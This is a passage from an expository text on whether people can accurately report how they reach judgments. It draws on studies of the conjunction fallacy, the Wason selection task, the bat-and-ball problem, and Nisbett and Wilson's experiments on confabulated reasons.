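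Informal interviews also suggest that only a few of the people who bet on the die had noticed that one sequence contained the other. In the plainest versions of the Linda problem, people generally did notice that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. So a dice player who says "I didn't see that" is probably right about what went wrong, but a failure to notice usually doesn't explain the Linda error.

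### What people said when researchers confronted them

In interviews and class discussions after the Linda experiments, Tversky and Kahneman found that people without statistical training saw that one statement included the other but did not see that this settled which was more probable. They compared these people to a young child who expects the amount of water to stay the same when someone pours it into another container, but judges that the taller container holds more because it looks that way.

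Most of the untrained respondents did not try to defend their answers. One accepted the conjunction rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

Declining to defend an answer is weak evidence that people cannot report how they chose it. Once Anna accepts the conjunction rule, she can no longer defend her answer, but she can still truthfully say that she went by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman don't count the explanations people gave, so we can't tell from the interviews how many mentioned resemblance.

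The remark about opinion could also mean several things. The respondent may have taken the question from the start as a request for an impression of Linda, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer's account would suggest. Or the respondent may have seen no difference between an impression and a probability, or may have made the remark to save face after a mistake.

A group of 24 physicians, mostly residents at Stanford Hospital, had a similar discussion about their answers to the medical problems. They did not defend their answers either, though some mentioned "the nature of clinical experience". Most seemed surprised and dismayed to have made such an elementary error. Their dismay is good evidence that they had not noticed the error, but they could have known all along that they were looking for the symptoms typical of the illness. The comment about clinical experience might be a vague description of doing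 this, or it might equally be an excuse. A doctor in front of colleagues also has reasons to keep any defence short.

Tversky and Kahneman did rely on one kind of self-report. They cited the answers of 62 other physicians, 60 of whom said they had not taken each symptom to be the patient's only one. But the instructions had already reminded the physicians that a patient could have more than one of the conditions. A physician who forgot this while ranking the symptoms and remembered it at the final question would have given the same answer as one who kept it in mind throughout. The 60 denials may well be true, but they would be stronger evidence if the instructions had not made that answer look correct.

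Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, also looked at how people consciously understood the statements in four of the 1983 problems. They treat understanding a question as a judgment under uncertainty, because a listener has to infer what the speaker means. If Anna took "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, her answer breaks no rule. Her report of that reading therefore matters a great deal, but she could also have settled on the reading afterwards to make her answer sensible.

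Tversky and Kahneman even use self-reports to decide whether to call an error a fallacy. They use the word when most people who make the error are inclined, after a suitable explanation, to accept three things: that the error was not trivial and they would probably have repeated it in similar problems, that it lay in their thinking and not merely in the wording, and that they should have known the answer or how to find it. Someone who had misread the question would be more likely to say that she knew the answer all along.

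This test assumes that people can tell whether they misunderstood the question or reasoned badly. That fits badly with the sweeping claim that people know nothing about how they reached their answers. The two can be reconciled if people know how they understood a question but not what influenced their answer. Even so, people may agree that they made a mistake because a psychologist has just said so. Tversky and Kahneman note that students often claim after an exam to have known the answer.

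The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have used people's reactions to help decide which rule is the right standard for a problem. Their understanding/acceptance principle holds that a rule gains support if people accept it more readily the better they understand it. When they explained the standard solutions to two other disputed probability problems, people showed no strong tendency to move towards them. Hardman (2001) replied in *The understanding/acceptance principle* that there was little evidence that anyone could apply the principle successfully. Even if the principle can be applied, it concerns which rule is justified, not how someone reached an answer. Someone who guessed the Linda answer and someone who judged by resemblance might both accept the conjunction rule afterwards, so their acceptance would not show which of them had guessed.

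### What Anna could know about her own answer

Tversky and Kahneman's three ways for resemblance to affect a judgment differ in what Anna could report.

She had no figures for bank tellers, so she may have deliberately gone by how well each description fitted Linda. In that case, she would be aware of everything important about the process, and if she said that she went by resemblance, her report would be accurate. If she had used another strategy, she could have reported that instead.

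Anna may have tried to judge probability and let resemblance sway her without intending it. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to looking at a picture of two objects drawn the same size, where one appears to be farther away. The distant one looks larger as an object, which is reasonable, but it also looks larger on the page. Observers know the difference between an object's size and the size of its image, and they don't intend to use one to estimate the other. In the same way, Anna would know that Linda seemed like a feminist but might not know that this impression had raised her estimate, so she could sincerely deny using resemblance and be wrong.

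Alternatively, the respondent may not have distinguished resemblance from probability. She would then say that Linda is more like a feminist bank teller and therefore more likely to be one. She would be right about the comparison she made, but she could not report that she had swapped one question for the other, because she took them to be the same.

Anna could say the same sentence about Linda in all three cases. It would fully describe the deliberate strategy. If resemblance had swayed her unintentionally, the sentence would mention the right impression, but she might offer it only as a fact about Linda, not as the cause of her answer.

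Answers to the health survey hint at how these cases might differ. People who made the error there might have misread "are over 55 and have had a heart attack" as a question about how common heart attacks are among men over 55. Tversky and Kahneman put that question to 55 other students, whose average estimate was 59 percent. In the original survey, those who made the error gave an average estimate of 45 percent for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, so they had not all answered the other question. They may have answered the right question with estimates raised by the link between age and heart attacks, or some may have misread the question while others did not. A respondent who says that older men have more heart attacks may have named a real influence on her estimate, but she is unlikely to know how many percentage points it added.

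The rival accounts imply that Anna's remark is incomplete or mistaken. If she was judging how strongly the sketch supported each statement, she left that out. If random errors in memory reversed two nearly equal estimates, she had no way to notice, so she would be unaware of her own process, but that process would not be the representativeness heuristic.

### Explanations in writing and aloud

People who answer correctly may not have used the conjunction rule. In *Measurement of the conjunction error in social judgment*, Knoth, Benassi and Geher (2009) collected people's justifications as well as their choices. In two of their studies, the structure of the task affected how many people chose the single statement as more probable, but relatively few justified their answer by the conjunction rule. In a third study, the choices and justifications agreed.

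A rise in correct answers can therefore overstate how many people have understood the rule. Some people may have used the rule without being able to put it into words. But some of the students who thought aloud for Hertwig and Gigerenzer reached the right answer without it, by thinking that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller. Someone looking for a respectable reason would be unlikely to choose such a poor one, which makes it more believable as a description of what those students were thinking.

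Thinking aloud also has the advantage that people speak while still working on the problem, so they rely less on memory and have less time to prepare a defence. Their remarks can still leave things out. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, describe an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic with problems in which a stereotype conflicts with the relative sizes of two groups. In one problem, a psychologist picks a description at random from those of 995 women and five men. It describes Jo, a 23-year-old who is finishing an engineering degree and likes to spend Friday nights out with friends, listening to loud music and drinking beer. Participants say whether Jo is more likely to be a man or a woman.

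People who chose the man hardly ever mentioned that the sample contained far more women, not even to dismiss the fact. Other measurements suggest that the group sizes affected them anyway. In a brain-scanning experiment with problems of this kind, a region that researchers associate with detecting conflict was more active when the group sizes and the stereotype pointed to different answers, even when people went with the stereotype.

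### Doubts that people do not explain

Brain activity need not affect what a person thinks, so De Neys and colleagues looked for a sign of conflict in people's confidence. They gave 147 students in Leuven two problems each, one about Linda and one about Bill, the dull accountant. In the ordinary version of Bill's problem, the students chose between "plays in a rock band" and "is an accountant and plays in a rock band". In the control version, they chose between "is an accountant" and the same combination, so resemblance and the conjunction rule both favoured "is an accountant". After each problem, the students rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100 percent.

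Only 24 percent answered the ordinary version correctly, compared with almost 96 percent for the control. People were about 10 points less confident in their answers to the ordinary version, and the difference was just as clear among those who got it wrong. De Neys and colleagues concluded that people who commit the fallacy sense that their answer is questionable, even if they cannot name the rule it breaks.

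A simpler explanation is that students were less confident in the ordinary version because neither option fits Bill well. Both put him in a rock band, whereas the control version let students pick "is an accountant", which fits him well. That alone might make someone less sure, even if they had never heard of the conjunction rule. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2016), in *Lax monitoring versus logical intuition*, are among the critics who think the content or format of the problems could explain the difference in confidence.

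The result was also weaker, and not statistically significant by the usual standard, when De Neys and colleagues used only the first problem each student solved. At that point, students could not have learned from comparing the two versions.

Problems like Jo's avoid the objection about fit, because researchers can keep the description and swap the group sizes. De Neys and colleagues gave six of these problems to 247 other students, who correctly answered only 20 percent of those in which the stereotype and the group sizes conflicted. Confidence was again about 10 points lower on these conflicting problems, and here the drop also appeared on the first problem. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) also reports a small drop, from an average rating of 5.54 to 5.27, when people had to answer quickly.

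But people also lose confidence when there is no valid rule to break. The four experiments in *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (2022) included problems in which the group sizes conflicted with the stereotype but were irrelevant to the question. People took longer over these problems and felt less sure of their answers, just as they did when the group sizes mattered. Lower confidence is therefore a sign that people have noticed conflicting information, but it does not show that they have understood why it should change their answer.

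These experiments reveal a gap in what people report. People who choose the stereotype rarely mention group sizes while thinking aloud, yet group sizes affect how confident other people are in the same kind of answer. This is almost the reverse of the popular claim about Linda, because the unmentioned part is the statistical information rather than the heuristic. The students who rated their confidence also couldn't explain their answers on the scale, and some might have been able to say what bothered them if the researchers had asked.

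De Neys and colleagues also tested 109 adolescents with an average age of 13 and 126 with an average age of 16. Both groups got more than 80 percent of the conflicting problems wrong. The older group's confidence fell by 10 points on those problems, and the younger group's fell by 4. So people who give the same wrong answer can differ in how much they doubt it, and error counts don't measure this difference.

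### Changing the process but not the answer

To find out whether Anna's stated reason reflects how she reached her answer, researchers would need to compare people who give the same answer but reach it in different ways. Teaching people the conjunction rule doesn't provide that comparison, because it changes some of their answers. *Transfer Success on the Linda Problem* (Truong, 2022) replicated an earlier finding that explicit teaching reduces errors on the problem. People who change their answer will give a different reason whether or not they know how they reached either answer.

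An experimenter could instead vary when people read the sketch. One group would read it before choosing between the two statements. The experimenter would tell the other group only that Linda is a 31-year-old woman and that most earlier participants had picked the feminist bank teller. This group would read the sketch after choosing. The experimenter would then ask everyone who picked the feminist bank teller what led them to choose it. They would all have given the same answer and read the same sketch, but the sketch could have influenced the choice only in the group that read it first.

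Let R stand for giving resemblance as the reason. The measure of tracking is the difference between two rates:

P(R, sketch read before choosing) − P(R, sketch read after choosing)

Suppose 80 percent of the people who read the sketch first give resemblance as their reason, and 20 percent of those who read it afterwards do. If the groups are the same size, there is an 80 percent chance that someone who gives this reason read the sketch first, because 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = .80. If the rates were 80 and 75 percent instead, the chance would be only about 52 percent, because 80 ÷ (80 + 75) is about .52. Many people in the first group would still be telling the truth, but their reason would be almost useless as evidence of how they chose.

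With a single problem, people might remember that they had chosen before reading anything. The experimenter could make this harder to remember by using many characters, mixing the two orders and asking for reasons at the end, but people would then be explaining choices they remembered less well.

This design would show whether people can tell if they are judging by resemblance or following the crowd. To test whether resemblance also sways people without their knowledge, the experimenter could give each participant many sketches and tell half the participants to ignore how well each description fits. Some of those told to ignore the fit would probably still rate the fitting combinations as more probable than the single statements. If they sincerely said they had ignored the fit, but their ratings followed it as closely as everyone else's, they would be wrong about how they had reached their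 ratings, which would directly support the claim that people are unaware of the heuristic. If they said they had tried to ignore the fit and could not, they would have made the same error while knowing what caused it.

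## Reasons written after the answer in logic and arithmetic problems

If two people reach the same answer to the Linda problem by different routes, their reasons should differ. In 1975 the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found that reasons can also differ when the route is apparently the same. People given two versions of a logic puzzle made the same choices in both but explained them in two different ways. Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace today's theories of fast and slow thinking partly to that work.

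### The four cards

Wason introduced the puzzle, known as the selection task, in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show B, D, 3 and 7. A rule about these four cards says, "If there is a B on one side, then there is a 3 on the other." Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Only a card with a B and some number other than 3 would break the rule.

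- The B card might have another number on the back, so you must turn it over.
- The D card has no B, so it cannot break the rule.
- The 3 card cannot break the rule either, whatever letter is on the back.
- The 7 card might have a B on the back, so you must turn it over.

The right answer is B and 7. Fewer than 10 percent of people give it, as Lucas (2007) notes in *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task*. Most choose B and 3, or B alone.

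Adding the word "not" changes the rule to "If there is a B on one side, then there is not a 3 on the other." Only a card with both a B and a 3 would break this rule, so the correct cards to turn over are now B and 3, which was the wrong answer for the first rule. The 7 can be left alone.

People choose much the same cards either way. Lucas gave both kinds of rule to 30 students at the University of Derby. The letters and numbers varied between problems, but written in terms of B and 3, the share choosing each card was:

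| Card | "If B, then 3" | "If B, then not 3" |
|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 87% |
| D | 17% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 63% |
| 7 | 10% | 10% |

Wason at first thought people were trying to prove the rule true. That would explain why they chose B and 3 for the plain rule, because a card with both would fit it. But someone trying to prove the negative rule true should choose B and 7, and hardly anyone chose the 7. In 1973 Evans and Lynch had already found that people tend to pick the cards the rule mentions, whether or not it contains the word "not". They called this matching bias.

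Factors other than matching also influence people's choices. When the rule began "If there is not a B", 60 percent of Lucas's students chose the other letter and 43 percent chose the B. Evans's explanation is that "if" draws attention to the situation in which the condition holds, while "not" leaves attention on the thing denied, just as "I did not go shopping" is still about shopping.

### Two kinds of reason for the same cards

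Wason and Evans gave the same people a plain rule and a negative one and asked them to justify their choice of cards. According to Lucas, people picked the matching cards both times, but they talked about proving the rule false, which is the right approach, only when it was negative, and about proving it true when it was plain.

Anyone who understood that the task was to look for a card that breaks the rule could have used that idea in both versions, and with the plain rule it would have led them to the 7. If the good reasons described what had guided people's choices, the same people must have stopped understanding this when the rule lacked the word "not". Wason and Evans thought it more likely that people had picked the matching cards without knowing why, then found whatever justification the rule allowed.

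The justification may itself come from matching. Suppose Carla has picked the B card and wonders what might be on the back. She thinks of a 3 because the rule mentions a 3. Under the plain rule a 3 would fit, so she says she wants to prove the rule true. Under the negative rule a 3 would break it, so she says she wants to prove the rule false. Her thought is the same both times, but it gives her a poor reason under the plain rule and a good one under the negative rule. Evans later added that people stop looking once they have found a justification of either kind, since their task is to decide whether the rule is true or false.

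Neither the minister's reason nor Carla's shows how she reached her conclusion. The minister who votes for a sugar tax would give reporters the same reason whatever her motive, and Carla's reason changes even though, on this account, her process stays the same.

But Wason and Evans did not observe the process directly. People may look for confirmation under the plain rule, while the words "not a 3" in the negative rule may make them think of the 3 that would break it. If so, they would choose the same cards through two different processes, and both sets of stated reasons would be accurate.

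Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offer another account in which choosing the 3 is sensible. They propose that people choose the cards they expect to learn most from and assume that the things a rule mentions are rare. Suppose a pack of 1,000 cards has ten with a B and ten with a 3. If the plain rule is true of the pack, all ten Bs are on cards with a 3, so every 3 has a B on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only about one 3 in 100 does. You therefore learn a lot by turning over a 3, but little by turning over a 7, because you would probably find no B on the 7 in either case. Someone who says she wanted to see whether the 3 had a B on the back could be giving a true reason, and a reasonable one if she thinks of the four cards as a sample from a larger pack.

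A 1996 experiment by Evans and two colleagues counts against both of these defences. They replaced cards such as the 7 with cards that read "not 3", so that every card showed something named in the rule. Matching bias fell, although people did not give the correct answer more often. Someone looking for confirmation, a counterexample or information should treat a 7 and a "not 3" alike, unless she fails to see that a 7 is not a 3. The wording on the cards evidently affects people's choices, and a reason about proving or disproving the rule omits this influence.

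Wason had earlier taken people's reasons as a sign of understanding. In 1972 he and Goodwin collected written justifications for choices, using only plain rules. People who chose the right cards wrote about proving the rule false, and people who made the usual mistakes wrote about proving it true. The reasons would fit the answers in this way if people had described their thinking accurately, but also if they had chosen their cards first and then worked out how to justify them.

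### Justifying an answer that someone else supplied

In 1976 Evans and Wason gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they received, and were generally very confident that those reasons were correct.

The researchers asked these people to defend an answer they had been given, not to explain a choice of their own, so they were not confabulating. A researcher had also told them the answer was right, which is fair evidence and may have made them more confident. We therefore cannot learn from the experiment how often people invent reasons for their own choices. But confidence does seem a poor guide to how someone reached an answer, because these people felt sure of their reasons for an answer they had not reached themselves.

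People can also stick with a choice they have come to doubt. The magazine Nautilus quotes one of Wason's participants from the 1960s, who felt "very unhappy" about the original choice but would still pick the same cards if given the task again. This could be because the choice was never based on an argument, or because the participant only half understood the explanation and did not trust it.

### What people say while they are choosing

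Reasons written after a choice cannot show when a person first thought of them. Lucas therefore asked her 30 students to think aloud while they worked. She counted how often they mentioned each card's visible side and how often they mentioned what might be on the back. She left out mentions made while announcing the final choice, since these would have inflated the count for chosen cards.

On average, the students mentioned the back of a card 0.98 times if they chose that card and 0.16 times if they rejected it. To reject the 7 for a good reason, they would have had to consider what was behind it, and they rarely did. Of their remarks about the back of a card, 64 percent were about the letter or number in the rule, 35 percent were about its absence, as in "not a 3", and less than 1 percent named some other particular letter or number.

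Lucas took this as support for Evans. She argued that if thinking about the backs of the cards had helped people decide, they would sometimes have thought about a card and then rejected it, which would have weakened the link between mentioning a card and choosing it.

The recordings do not show whether the choice or the reasoning came first, though. Carla might notice only the B and the 3, ask herself whether the back of each could matter, and choose them because she thinks it could. She would talk mostly about the cards she chose, just as she would if she had chosen first and justified afterwards. Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne propose a process of this kind, in which people picture only the cases that the rule brings to mind and then choose whichever of those cards could affect whether the rule is true. On their account, matching limits what people consider, but people still choose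 partly by reasoning.

They also suggest that some people read the rule as working in both directions, so that every 3 must have a B behind it. On that reading, a 3 with a D behind it would break the rule, and Carla would be right to check the 3. She would have to turn over all four cards to be consistent, but her reason for choosing the 3 would be sound.

Evans's theory implies that people glance at the cards they reject without thinking about what is on the back. In a second experiment, Lucas had 30 other students answer yes or no for every card. The students still mentioned the backs of chosen cards more often, at a rate of 0.67 compared with 0.37 for rejected cards, but the rate for rejected cards was more than double the 0.16 in the first experiment. Apparently, people can think about the back of a card and then reject it, and do so more often when they have to give an answer about that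 card.

### Where people look

In 1996, Evans measured how long people considered each card to test whether they were justifying their choices. He asked them to point a computer mouse at whichever card they were considering. They should spend about the same time on each card if they examined every one before deciding, but longer on the cards they chose if they only justified those that had caught their attention. They did spend longer on the cards they chose, in some cases by as much as 13 seconds.

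The psychologist Max Roberts thought the method itself could have produced this difference, because people can glance at a card without moving the mouse, forget to move it while they think, or hesitate before clicking. When he showed the cards one at a time and required a yes or no for each, the difference disappeared. When he asked people to mark the cards they did not want, they spent longer on those cards.

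Ball, Lucas and colleagues (2003), in *Inspection times and the selection task*, replaced the mouse with equipment that followed people's eyes. Lucas reports the average number of seconds that students spent looking at each card in five experiments of this kind:

| What the students did | Students | Chosen cards | Rejected cards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed at the cards they chose | 34 | 2.16 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
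| Pressed a button before pointing | 30 | 5.33 | 3.34 | 1.99 |
| Answered yes or no for every card | 31 | 2.74 | 2.10 | 0.64 |
| Answered yes or no with the rule out of sight | 30 | 3.31 | 2.92 | 0.39 |
| Answered yes or no while thinking aloud | 31 | 8.48 | 5.39 | 3.09 |

The students looked longer at the cards they chose in every experiment, so Roberts's objections cannot explain the whole effect. In the second experiment, for example, the measurement stopped when students pressed the button, before they pointed at anything.

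However, a difference of half a second leaves little time to compose a justification. Lucas considered whether the students justified their choices while rereading the rule, which they did seven or eight times per problem on average in the first three experiments. In the fourth, she gave them 30 seconds to memorise the rule and took it away before showing the cards. The difference stayed small, and she concluded that people justify their choices very quickly because the rule supplies the letter or number that they imagine on the back. That may be right, but the students could also have used the 30 seconds to decide which cards to choose before they saw any.

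Lucas ran the fifth experiment to test whether thinking aloud changes how people solve the problem. The equipment failed to record their speech, so she had only the eye movements. She had said beforehand that a much larger difference in looking times would be a sign of interference, and she concluded that thinking aloud had not interfered. Yet the difference was nearly five times as large as in the third experiment, which used the same yes-or-no format in silence. The comparison is rough because different students took part. Still, people who have to keep talking may look longer at the cards they favour and find more reasons for choosing them. If so, the think-aloud recordings would exaggerate how much people justify their choices when they work in silence.

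A long look at a card also doesn't show what the person is thinking. In *Eye-Movements and Reasoning*, Ball, Lucas and Phillips (2005) found that people looked longer at the cards they chose by a similar margin when the rules were about what people may or must do. Some of these rules, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, lead people to the right cards. Extra time on the chosen cards is therefore compatible with good or bad reasoning, and with reasoning before or after the choice.

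### Fast answers that are already right

Researchers use two-response studies to separate a first answer from the thinking that follows it. People first answer under conditions that limit deliberation, such as a short deadline, then see the problem again and answer without hurrying.

Several of these studies use the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

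x + (x + 1) = 1.10

so 2x is 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

Psychologists have often used this problem to illustrate how people correct a first answer. On this view, 10 cents comes to mind at once, and people who answer correctly do so by stopping to check. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, challenged this view with seven studies of the problem. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* describes the main result of their work and similar studies: few people end with the right answer, but many of those who do gave it the first time.

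When an explanation is correct, it is easy to assume that it describes how the person reached the answer. Suppose Carla answers 5 cents within the deadline and later writes out the equation. The equation proves that her answer is right, but she may have thought of it only after answering. Her speed does not prove that she did, since someone with enough practice might solve the equation before the deadline.

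Researchers can also check a person's explanation against their first answer. Carla might say that she thought of 10 cents, noticed that the total would come to $1.20 and changed her mind. Her explanation is supported if her first recorded answer was 10 cents and doubtful if it was 5 cents. A first answer of 5 cents does not rule it out, because she could have thought of 10 cents before she typed anything.

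People who get the problem wrong may find it easier to explain accurately how they reached their answer. Someone who says "I took a dollar from $1.10" has named a calculation that gives 10 cents. If she did that calculation, she has accurately described a faulty method, as Anna may have.

In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys compared people's first and final answers with their cognitive capacity. Capacity correlated more strongly with being right the first time (.44) than with correcting a wrong first answer (.22). A clear explanation from a clever person is therefore weak evidence that she reached the answer by the steps she describes.

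### Thinking that defends the first answer or overturns it

In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and two colleagues proposed a model that allows for both justification and correction. A problem first brings one or more answers to mind, and the one that comes most easily becomes the person's first answer. If she notices nothing that conflicts with it, she gives that answer with little more thought. If she does notice a conflict, she thinks harder. She may look for support for her first answer, which Pennycook and his colleagues call rationalization, or set it aside and work out another.

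Two people may both feel that something is odd about the answer of 10 cents. One adds the prices and finds that they come to $1.20. The other repeats the subtraction, gets 10 cents again and feels reassured. Both have deliberated, and both can give a reason that they really did think of.

Deliberation plays a larger role in the model than in Wason and Evans's account, and some results from the card task support this. In 2001 Roberts and Newton gave people only two seconds to decide about each card. Matching rose slightly with some rules, which suggests that people with more time abandon some of their matching choices. But the choices of people with more time were not significantly more logical.

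Aidan Feeney and Simon Handley gave people a second rule, such as "if there is an L, then there is a 3", alongside "if there is a B, then there is a 3". Fewer people chose the 3 when they saw both rules. Feeney and Handley concluded that people do think about what is behind that card, and that the second rule reminds them it could be something other than a B. Lucas replies that adding a second rule changes the task and prompts people to think about the 3 more carefully.

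Even if she is right, the result suggests that a justification can help people stick to a choice. Carla may notice the 3 only because the rule mentions it, then keep it because she thinks a 3 ought to have a B behind it. Once she learns that an L could be there instead, she has less reason to turn the card over and may drop it. If nobody shows her the second rule and she says she chose the 3 to see whether there was a B behind it, her reason explains why she kept the card but not why she first noticed it.

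## How people construct explanations of their own choices

On Wason and Evans's account, Carla picks the cards mentioned in the rule and then justifies the choice in whatever way the rule allows. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a broader theory of where such reasons come from. It also covers everyday questions, such as why someone took a job or likes a friend.

If someone asks how you remembered your mother's maiden name, you will probably say that it just came to you, but if they ask why you like a friend, you will have plenty to say. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the mental process in either case, so they had to explain why people can answer the second question so easily.

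### Picking a plausible cause

According to Nisbett and Wilson, a person explaining her own judgment considers what might have influenced it and picks whatever seems likely to have had that effect, rather than looking back at how she reached it. She draws on general theories about causes. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are assumptions she shares with most people around her, such as that flowers make people happy. She may also have noticed patterns in her own life, such as always being grumpy after a bad round of golf. If none of these helps, she can look for a possible cause whose meaning is close to that of the effect.

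"Telling More Than We Can Know" gives the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't at this one. An outsider might not know who those enemies are, so the man has some advantage in explaining his own enjoyment, but it comes from knowing more facts about himself, not from having observed what put him in a good mood.

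Nisbett and Wilson compared this way of choosing a cause to representativeness, which Tversky and Kahneman had described a few years earlier. A cause seems right if it resembles the sort of thing that usually produces the effect. Anna may therefore have used resemblance twice, first to judge Linda and then to explain her judgment.

Under this theory, stated reasons can be true. If a stranger hits a man and leaves, the man will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be right. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and there are few other plausible causes. They expected more mistakes about judgments made long ago, and about the influence of events that did not happen or of the order in which people see things.

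### The stockings

Nisbett and Wilson, posing as consumer researchers, showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. In another survey, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns, and they also tended to favour the one on the right.

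Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that these denials may have been correct. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each pair to the previous one if it is at least as good. Because the pairs are identical, she prefers each new pair to the one before and ends up with the rightmost, without having thought about position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

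On this account, the immediate cause of the choice is the shopper's comparison of the stockings' quality. Position is at most a remote cause, because it affects the order in which she sees them. The interviewers did not ask whether she had compared the pairs one after another, so they did not show that she was unaware of the immediate cause.

The rule is a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because people in the study did look from left to right, and Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that shoppers might hold off choosing the garments they see first. The rule explains the denials better than the stated reasons. Under it, shoppers choose the fourth pair because it is no worse than the others and comes last. A shopper who says that it was the sheerest leaves out its position and describes a difference that did not exist. She may have believed in the difference when she chose, like Sylvia, or thought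 of it only when the interviewer asked. Ingram and Prochownik (2014), in *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, call the distinction between immediate and remote causes a weak point in Newell and Shanks's argument, and say that it does not rule out unconscious influences. A habit of favouring the last of several equal items could be one such influence.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who use the stocking study against introspection mistake the psychological causes of a decision-making process for the process itself, and confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or looking back on what one did. On this view, a shopper could be well aware of comparing the stockings, hesitating and settling on a pair, yet not know what tipped her towards it. This objection limits what the study can show about introspection. It is less help to someone who asks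 the shopper why she chose that pair, because they usually want to know what tipped her towards it.

The psychologists Smith and Miller (1978) had also argued that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and defined causes in a way that made them impossible for individuals to detect. For instance, the effect of an item's position appears only when someone counts the choices of many shoppers, which no single shopper can do.

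The stocking study is also an unusual test because nobody had a good reason to prefer any of the pairs, so anyone who named a difference in quality was wrong. People who explained their choices badly in this study could still explain them well when they had real reasons.

### The two cords and the detergent

In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss, people had a real solution to explain. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. People had to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. They soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one of the cords, and Maier kept asking for another. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he wandered past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to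 a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other cord.

Maier then asked how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned Maier's hint.

Maier had also tried a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which did not help people solve the problem. He showed some people this useless hint before the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory well, because a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does. Forgetting alone can't easily explain the result either, since these people remembered a hint but credited the wrong one.

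Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the professor's image of monkeys might have come before the solution and even helped him reach it, but they distinguished reporting a thought along the way from reporting how one thought led to the next. Newell and Shanks's distinction is also useful here, because the moving cord may have worked by making people think of swinging. Someone who mentions that thought but not the cord leaves out where the idea came from, but may be right about what happened next.

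Spatial reasoning may be especially hard to put into words, so Nisbett and Wilson ran a test with words. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from about 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they had given each answer, students hardly ever mentioned the pairs, though nearly all of the students could remember nearly all of the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

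Many of these reasons may have been true. About half of the students who gave the expected word after learning the pairs would have given it anyway. Even for the others, "ocean" could bring Tide to mind only if they already knew the brand. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the influences they studied were often only part of the cause, and that people could be right to say that something else had mattered more.

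When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. To judge whether these students really knew, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pairs had influenced. The results for the eight expected words ranged from 0 to 244 percent, so for some words, far more students reported an influence than were estimated to have been influenced. Students who said yes may have been agreeing that an influence was plausible.

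Some of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson cite show less clearly what people failed to report. In 1970 Michael Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a pill with no active ingredient. They told some participants that it would cause alertness and a fast heartbeat, and this group reported falling asleep 28 percent faster than on earlier nights, supposedly because they blamed their restlessness on the pill instead of their own worries. Others, who heard that the pill would relax them, took 42 percent longer. When the researchers asked for an explanation, people mentioned things like an exam that was now over or a quarrel that was ending. They said they had forgotten about the pill after taking it, and they did not recognise the researchers' account of their thinking.

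Smith and Miller suspected that Nisbett and Wilson wanted to protect theories of this kind. Such a theory predicts that people will attribute their restlessness to the pill, but people's reports gave no sign that they had. If people can't report such processes, the lack of such reports doesn't count against the theory. But people might also have been right that they never thought this way. Nisbett and Wilson had already argued that the process hardly matters, because the experiment shows that something about the pills or the instructions affected people's sleep, and nobody mentioned either. This is a fair point about what changed their sleep, but it does not show that people were wrong about their own thoughts.

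### A teacher's accent

People sometimes reverse cause and effect when they explain their own judgments. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. In one he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrusted his students. The students then rated how much they liked him, as well as his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating.

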